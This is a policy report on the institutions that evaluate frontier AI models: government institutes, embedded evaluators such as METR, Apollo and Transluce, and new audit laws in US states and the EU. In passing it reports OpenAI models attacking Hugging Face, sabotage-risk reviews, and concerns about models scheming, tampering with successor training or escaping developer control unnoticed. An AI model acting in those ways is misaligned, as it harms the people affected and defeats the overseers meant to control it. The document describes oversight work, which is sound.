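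The institute may soon do more of the work that private evaluators sell. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham offered the institute's help with independent evaluation to AI companies and its expertise to other countries. A developer that can get a respected government test may see less reason to hire a private evaluator. But Burnham also wants an international agreement under which independent experts check how developers manage risks, which would give evaluators more work.

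Nobody knows which safety methods will work, which is a reason to want both the institute and independent evaluators. The institute advised Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Several teams trying different methods have a better chance of finding out which ones work. The institute similarly wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation gains from having more groups attempt rigorous tests.

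### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He also thought the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

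The letter ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. Kyle wrote that other parts of his department were handling those issues, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports efforts to reduce bias and discrimination. He also set up a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. Loss of human control over AI stayed on the agenda, since Kyle warned that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

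Kyle and Hogarth both played down the change. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Kyle as promising that the institute's work "won't change" and Hogarth as saying that its focus had been on security from the start. The institute's 2023 founding document doesn't support Hogarth's account. In it, the UK government listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and privacy harms among the first subjects for evaluation, and suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias.

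Kyle's promise is more defensible, because the institute had already narrowed its work before it changed its name. By late 2024 its published priorities for "societal impacts" covered manipulation and the quality of AI advice but no longer included bias. The team had also added criminal misuse. The announcement may therefore have ended few active projects, but it turned what could have been a temporary choice into government policy.

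Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, told Say that he was "deeply concerned". He argued that the change left a range of harms unaddressed and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. He pointed out that the government-backed International AI Safety Report had described bias and discrimination as established harms.

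His organisation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, had a direct interest in the decision, because in 2023 the government had named it among the groups whose work the new institute's societal evaluations would build on. When the government dropped bias from the programme, researchers who studied it lost a well-funded official user for their findings. This sidelining has a traceable cause, since a named minister excluded bias in writing. Its extent is harder to judge, because the Fairness Innovation Challenge may have made up for some of the loss, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has since called the AI Security Institute's work "world-leading", as CEPA notes.

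Heidy Khlaaf raised a different objection. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, she welcomed signs that the UK institute might examine the military use of AI, but feared that superficial checks would allow systems to be approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships". Khlaaf knew the UK institute's early work well because she had led Trail of Bits' collaboration with the taskforce in 2023.

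Her concern applies to the institute under either name, because its access has always depended on companies' consent. It has taken some precautions, and Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. But the institute still has to keep good relations with the companies it examines, much as private evaluators do.

Some of the institute's social research continued. In 2025 it published a study showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and in June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. Both concern deception or influence, which are easier to present as security problems than unfair treatment by a hiring tool is.

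### Four ways of getting evaluations made

The British programme combines several ways of producing tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes four ways. One co-author works at the UK institute and another at Apollo.

| Who develops the test | Advantages | Disadvantages | Nearest British example |
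|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, security, classified knowledge | Expensive, does little for outside evaluators | The institute's own tests for cyberattacks and weapons |
| An institute with contractors | Specialist skills, easier oversight | Expensive, takes effort to coordinate | The 2023 work with Trail of Bits |
| Third parties with grants | More evaluators, repeated tests, room to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability | The bounty for new tests |
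| AI companies | Expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest | Developers' own tests, some of them run on Inspect |

Thurnherr and colleagues choose between these by first asking who has the skills, money, security clearance and access to models needed to develop a test. They then look for whoever in that group is fast and independent enough. If a developer's interests conflict with the public's, they also ask whether a government could detect a test that didn't work.

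They apply this method to three examples. Testing whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified information and deep access, so they assign it to government. For studies of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological knowledge, and for cyberattack tests that need only ordinary access to a model, they recommend funding several third parties and perhaps also requiring companies to develop tests.

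By these criteria, the UK probably keeps more work in-house than it needs to. Ilott and Leung describe how the institute's own team spent thousands of hours building test suites for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological misuse. Some of that work relies on secret information, but much of it could have gone to outside groups. Speed is the best defence of the British approach. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that an urgent test should go to whoever can produce it fastest, and in 2023 and 2024 there were few outside evaluators.

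That defence gets weaker as the field grows. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget were cut. The UK institute's funding is rising, so the danger isn't immediate, but a future government could cut that funding faster than donors could build replacements.

### Institutes assembled from existing bodies

Some countries created an institute largely by connecting existing organisations. France launched INESIA in early 2025 without setting up a new legal entity. It coordinates public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory LNE. Canada opened a small institute in its industry department in November 2024 and routed much of the research through its National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity. India planned a central hub linked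 to universities and other partners, and China's counterpart is an association of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks.

This design avoids one kind of duplication, because the state doesn't hire a second team to do what Inria or LNE already does. It is weaker evidence about independent evaluators, since most of the bodies involved were already public or academic. Members of a network can also keep repeating one another's work if nobody has the authority to divide it. Duplication can reappear between countries too, and CEPA warns that companies may face overlapping national tests. The UK has signed cooperation agreements with Canada, the United States, Germany and Australia that could reduce the overlap, but there is no good evidence yet that any of these arrangements has prevented a repeated test.

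### Verdict on the six measures

| Measure | Verdict on the UK institute | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Partial absorption. Some early researchers had worked at non-profits, but most named leaders came from companies and universities. | Each recruit's previous employer, and whether the groups they left could replace them |
| Money | Building on, on a modest scale, through grants and a bounty. | Payments to each evaluator, and whether any donor withdrew because of the institute |
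| Data | Uncertain. The institute holds results on more than 30 models, most of which outsiders can't see. | What evaluators shared with the institute and what they received in return |
| Access to models | The institute gained the most. There is no clear sign that private evaluators lost access because of it. | Developers' reasons for admitting the institute and refusing others |
| Published output | Building on. Inspect and its ready-made tests help outside groups, although many results stay private. | The share of tests published, and whether evaluators now publish less |
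| Choice of risks | Sidelining of research on bias, by a minister's written decision. | Whether bias researchers lost funding as well as an official user for their work |

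## Who tests AI models in the United States now that the federal centre has stopped publishing?

The US centre still tests AI models but no longer publishes its findings. Much of what outsiders have since learned about the safety of leading American models comes from private evaluators, some of whom now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These evaluators were already taking on that role before the centre stopped publishing. They see far more of the companies' work than they used to, but the companies still strongly influence how much of it the evaluators can publish.

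### How the centre stopped publishing

The centre used to work largely in the open. Its early work included joint tests with the UK institute and, according to NIST, a set of draft guidelines. The centre kept publishing after the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes how it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other language models. The centre used nine public benchmarks, in subjects such as cybersecurity and mathematics, and its own test, in which a model has to rewrite software tools in a different programming language.

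In May 2026 the centre gained access to more models through agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These covered models with few or no guardrails, which let testers measure what a model can do instead of how reliably it refuses. But the centre's director had lost the job in April, within days of starting, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

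President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, and the centre stopped publishing a week later. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources said that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Officials were also fighting over who should review the most powerful models before release. Testing continued, and the results went to other parts of the government, according to Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026).

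National security may justify withholding some results, but it is a poor reason to withhold comparisons like the DeepSeek one, which rested mostly on public benchmarks. The other reported reason, that the pause would last while the order took effect, has become less convincing because the centre was still not publishing five months later. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the public explanation still depends on unnamed sources.

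Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected early. In a letter on 30 June, he asked the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that the research helped American developers, and praised the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

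The administration has been secretive about its testing plans and results. In August 2026 it introduced a voluntary framework for testing AI models. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for records about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A White House official said the companies understood what the framework required. Without those documents, independent evaluators can't tell whether their tests repeat the government's or cover something it has missed.

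By mid-October the centre had its third name, CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

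With $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, the centre would struggle to test every important model in depth even if it could publish freely.

### What METR was already doing

METR had been publicly reviewing companies' safety claims since well before June 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report for the review.

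METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) then set out a larger plan to regularly assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. METR had also just tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release.

METR was willing to criticise a company that gave it access. In May 2026, a month before the centre stopped publishing, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The case relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, but still agreed that the risk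 was very low, partly because METR's own tests had shown that the model couldn't do this kind of work in key fields.

METR became much better known after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that summer. It investigated the attack, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about it to the US Senate on 30 September. On 22 September, METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

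### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

The Hugging Face attack also strengthened the case for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

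Companies often use a new model internally long before they sell it. If the model has aims its developers did not intend, it might do damage in that period, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to a warning, which nobody can find out by sending prompts to the finished product. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

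Anthropic was the first to promise independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

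The work had begun two months before the announcement. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

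METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic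 tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the increase in speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

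Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its broadest conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might read it differently if they could see it.

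The access produced a correction that an ordinary outsider could not have made. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that this version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

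In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public would be unlikely to hear such a judgement from the company.

### What OpenAI promised and what it delivered

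On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that examines their internal workings.

The published terms for three of the assessments can be set side by side.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
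|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up AI research | Whether models try to escape their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Staff interviews, internal tools and company data | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved employees | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
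| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact anything that is not public | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must normally confirm what employees say | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and no results on models used only inside the company |
| Right to disclose the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's plans at OpenAI were less settled. METR and OpenAI intended to look first for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR would set its own priorities within limits agreed with OpenAI. The two had only tentatively agreed on a second assessment, of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models.

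Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to count its work as public oversight.

All of this falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access.

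In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. These gaps matter because an evaluator can only ask for a document if it knows the document exists. Talking to employees or reading their old conversations might reveal a problem that nobody thought to put in the official files.

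Apollo can talk to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That disclosure keeps readers from being misled, but an employee with bad news may hesitate to talk if the company has to approve the conversation.

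The rule about internal models is probably the most damaging of Transluce's terms. Apollo argued for embedding on the grounds that serious risks can arise before a model goes on sale. Transluce will examine at least one internal model, but it can't publish the results. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read them.

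OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had acknowledged the difference between the pilot and Altman's promise. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI instead presented the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges from September.

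### Are the evaluators too close to the companies?

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators have too many ties to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work for METR.

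METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials add that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and people who have worked at the leading developers are well placed to judge what models can do.

The timing makes it less likely that the board seat influenced that particular investigation, but METR now plans further work at OpenAI. Transluce's agreement makes a committee of the foundation's board the last resort for disputes over access and redactions. If the same committee hears METR's disputes, METR should keep the investigator concerned away from its work at OpenAI. OpenAI's November announcement does include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

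METR's refusal of company money is more valuable, though METR accepts free model access and computing from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It can't spend these on salaries, so losing them would not put anyone out of work, but it would end the research, which may be what METR's staff care about most.

The ties exist because the pool of experts is small, but that doesn't make them harmless. A government body would face much the same problem, as the UK institute's recruitment from AI companies shows. Curi mentions larger and more distant alternatives, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients. Staff at such a firm have fewer friends in the laboratories, but the firm would want to keep its clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. The reviewers would then be rivals of the laboratories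 they review, and few competitors would agree to that.

The best evidence about METR's independence is its behaviour. It published a severe review of Anthropic's reasoning in May 2026, and by mid-August its staff were working in Anthropic's offices. In November it publicly questioned Anthropic's description of its own progress. METR has so far kept its access despite these criticisms, but both times it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. No embedded evaluator has yet had to announce that a company's main safety conclusion was wrong, so nobody knows whether METR would keep its access if it did so.

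The right to disclose redactions would help in such a case, since a company could not secretly delete the evidence and leave a reassuring summary. It does much less to help readers judge the evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related point about Anthropic's programme when she said that repeatable tests and evaluators' skill matter as well as access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also asks how to make sure such access leads to useful results.

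Embedding also takes up a large share of a small field's staff. Apollo has sent six people to OpenAI for four months. It had 15 to 20 staff in January, so unless it has grown a lot since, about a third of the organisation is at OpenAI. These people remain Apollo employees and can publish, so OpenAI hasn't absorbed them. But they can't examine other developers while they are there, and a company that sets the scope of their work has some influence over which risks they study.

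According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims. Apollo must now judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to resist control. Its experience should make it better at the job, but it may also find it awkward to report a flaw that its earlier work missed.

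Evaluators can cause security problems too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models. The theft involved no secret model, but a developer could reasonably cite it as a reason to limit what evaluators can take away. It is also one argument for having evaluators work on the company's own machines.

### Would this have happened anyway?

The Hugging Face attack explains the sudden interest in embedding private evaluators in AI companies better than the centre's halt in publishing does. Apollo gave the attack as a reason, and Altman made his promise soon after the details came out. The centre did stop publishing in June, before METR began working inside Anthropic in August and OpenAI signed up its assessors in November. But METR was already planning regular assessments of whole companies in November 2025, seven months before the halt, and had already published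 two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Apollo and OpenAI had also worked together before.

Embedded evaluation also doesn't replace most of what the centre used to publish. The centre compared models from different countries on the same tests, while METR's November report is about the pace of research inside one American company. Private groups could repeat the public benchmarks the centre used, but they can't draw on classified knowledge about weapons. The UK institute can draw on such knowledge, and it still publishes some results on American models. METR's pre-release evaluations, which it was already doing in 2025, come closest to a direct replacement.

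Federal policy has also influenced the private work. The administration prefers the industry to police itself, and Curi found that companies were competing to settle who would check their models while they waited for Congress or the White House to act. If OpenAI set up its assessments partly to honour the White House Accord, the government helped create demand for private evaluators by asking companies for promises. But Altman had made his broader pledge before the companies signed the Accord, and OpenAI had lobbied for a stronger federal centre, which counts against the idea that it hoped friendlier private evaluators would replace the centre.

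On this evidence, METR and Apollo would probably be working inside AI companies even if the centre had kept publishing. The halt made their reports more important because readers lost an official source to compare them with. When METR estimated in November that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, NPR reported that people in the field called for new regulation. They were relying on a private group's account of evidence that most of them could not see, and the centre had published nothing to check it against.

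The arrangement could also end quickly. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not agreed the details, and no federal law would require OpenAI to go ahead.

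## What do laws requiring or licensing outside evaluation do to the evaluators already at work?

Laws on outside evaluation have changed little for evaluators so far, because the main American ones do not apply until 2028 and 2029. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. That should give evaluators such as METR and Apollo paying customers and a legal right to see documents. But the Illinois and California laws also suit accounting firms, which could take much of the work.

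A law can create demand for evaluators by requiring developers to have an audit, or it can control supply by licensing auditors. If it only requires audits, evaluators can earn more money, but they have to compete for it with anyone who offers an audit, including firms that are lenient with their clients. If it only licenses auditors, it adds paperwork without bringing them customers. A law that does both can reshape the field. If ten companies needed an audit and the state had licensed only three auditors, those three could charge more and resist pressure from their clients, while every other evaluator would lose that market.

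### Illinois: developers must hire an auditor

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The state's House of Representatives had passed the bill by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first reaches that size, whichever is later.

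The audit is narrower than the evaluations METR and Apollo are known for. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor must report any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, but doesn't have to test a model. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test for bioweapons knowledge before each release. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test without asking whether the test was any good. METR's main criticism of Anthropic in May 2026 was about this kind of quality, because it thought a staff survey was too weak to support the company's conclusion.

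SB 315 may still increase demand for real testing. A company must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It must also state in the report accompanying each new model how far outside evaluators were involved, so a company that used none would have to disclose that publicly.

No state official approves the auditors. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It counts as independent if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other and its payment doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't define "financial interest", but the term usually means something like shares or a loan, so METR would probably qualify as independent even though it accepts free model access and computing from developers.

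The law helps evaluators most by giving them a right of access. The developer must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. By contrast, OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests. An Illinois developer can still make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their notes.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy from which it has removed trade secrets and security-sensitive details. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, so the auditor and the company may be the only ones who read all of it. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6 percent of annual revenue, while EU law allows fines of up to 3 percent.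 Some companies could treat a fine of that size as a price they are willing to pay, as parents in Haifa did with a day-care fine.

### California: a voluntary title and a compulsory register

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates an official title, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for granting and withdrawing the title. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of any "operational or management dependence" on the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee may not depend on its findings.

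No developer has to hire an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The original bill would have given developers a strong reason to hire a designated evaluator. In the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Legislators removed the risk that a lenient certificate would shield a careless company, but also most of the commercial value of designation.

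They also narrowed the kind of audit the law covers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a draft that counted both assessments against an "advanced safety standard" and checks on compliance with state law as audits. The final definition covers only the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator that wants to test for dangers no statute mentions gains little from it.

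From 1 January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts one of these compliance audits to register with the state first, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law would not normally cover a test of what a model can do, but it might cover a review of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. METR might therefore have to register to continue some of its reviews of Anthropic, though the agency or a court would have to settle that.

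Auditors register by describing their services, listing their certifications and filing their standard procedures. The agency publishes these details with a statement that the state doesn't endorse the auditors. It can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem.

AB 1405 defines independence in much more detail than the Illinois law. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or seek a job with a company while auditing it. An audit firm can't assign people to audit a company that employed them in a relevant role during the previous 12 months. If the law had been in force this autumn, METR could not have assigned its new recruit from Anthropic to audit that person's old work there. Apollo might not have been able to audit the OpenAI training methods it had helped to test, depending on how much it had shaped them. Because the field has only a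 few hundred people, such rules will disqualify some of those who know most about a particular company.

Licensed accountants get an easier route. The law deems them to meet its standards on independence, competence and report content if they follow their own profession's rules and the report covers the required subjects. Under one of those standards, the audit team must have any specialised expertise the subject needs. Accountants' professional rules also require competence, but the California Board of Accountancy, which has no particular knowledge of AI, would investigate complaints.

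The register could also be expensive for auditors. The agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), and the law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. The final scheme may cost less and attract many more auditors, but a flat fee would still be hardest for the smallest ones to afford.

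### Connecticut's pilot and the federal proposals

Connecticut is piloting approved evaluators on a small scale. HB 5222, enacted as *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five organisations. A policy research institute must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). With only five places, the department's view of who is expert and independent will largely decide which evaluators benefit.

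*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes Connecticut's pilot as voluntary for companies, which can use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. Connecticut therefore keeps a modest form of the incentive that California dropped. The evaluators will check AI systems against risk standards set by the state, so their work isn't limited to frontier models.

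Two proposals in Congress would create demand for outside evaluation and control who may provide it. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that a Republican and a Democrat released in June 2026, would have the US centre license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits, except over wilful misconduct, and override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.

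| Law or proposal | Who must act | From when | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | The state agency; developers and evaluators may choose to take part | Rules due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling or conducting compliance audits | 1 January 2029 | Nobody; the agency keeps a register |
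| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody; companies may volunteer | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Not law | The US centre |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | The largest frontier developers | Not law | Commerce Department |

Either federal scheme could matter more to evaluators than all the state laws together. Two compulsory assessments a year at every leading developer would give licensed evaluators steady income, and unlicensed evaluators could not compete for the work. Illinois has prepared for a federal scheme by letting developers meet its requirements by complying with federal requirements that are equivalent or stricter.

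The US centre would be a poor licensing body in its present state. It has a small budget and informal ties to the White House, where some officials already think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. If officials could refuse a licence for political reasons, they would gain power over groups that now need no permission to publish a test of a public model.

### The European Union: a requirement with a way out

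The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to testing the models themselves.

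The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint one. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

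The second exception makes the rule depend on how many evaluators the informal network has. When Apollo sends six people to OpenAI for four months, other developers can more plausibly say they found no one to evaluate their models. More money for training evaluators would therefore strengthen the Code more than stricter wording would.

To qualify under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and suitable security, but they don't need a licence. The Code therefore creates demand for evaluators without controlling their supply. It also asks signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to models after release.

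Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to evaluate models and appoint independent experts. It can draw these experts from its scientific panel of up to 60 specialists. The AI Act requires both appointed experts and panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Read strictly, that could rule out evaluators who do paid work for developers. A small evaluator may then have to choose between working for developers and working for the AI Office, and developers are likely to pay more.

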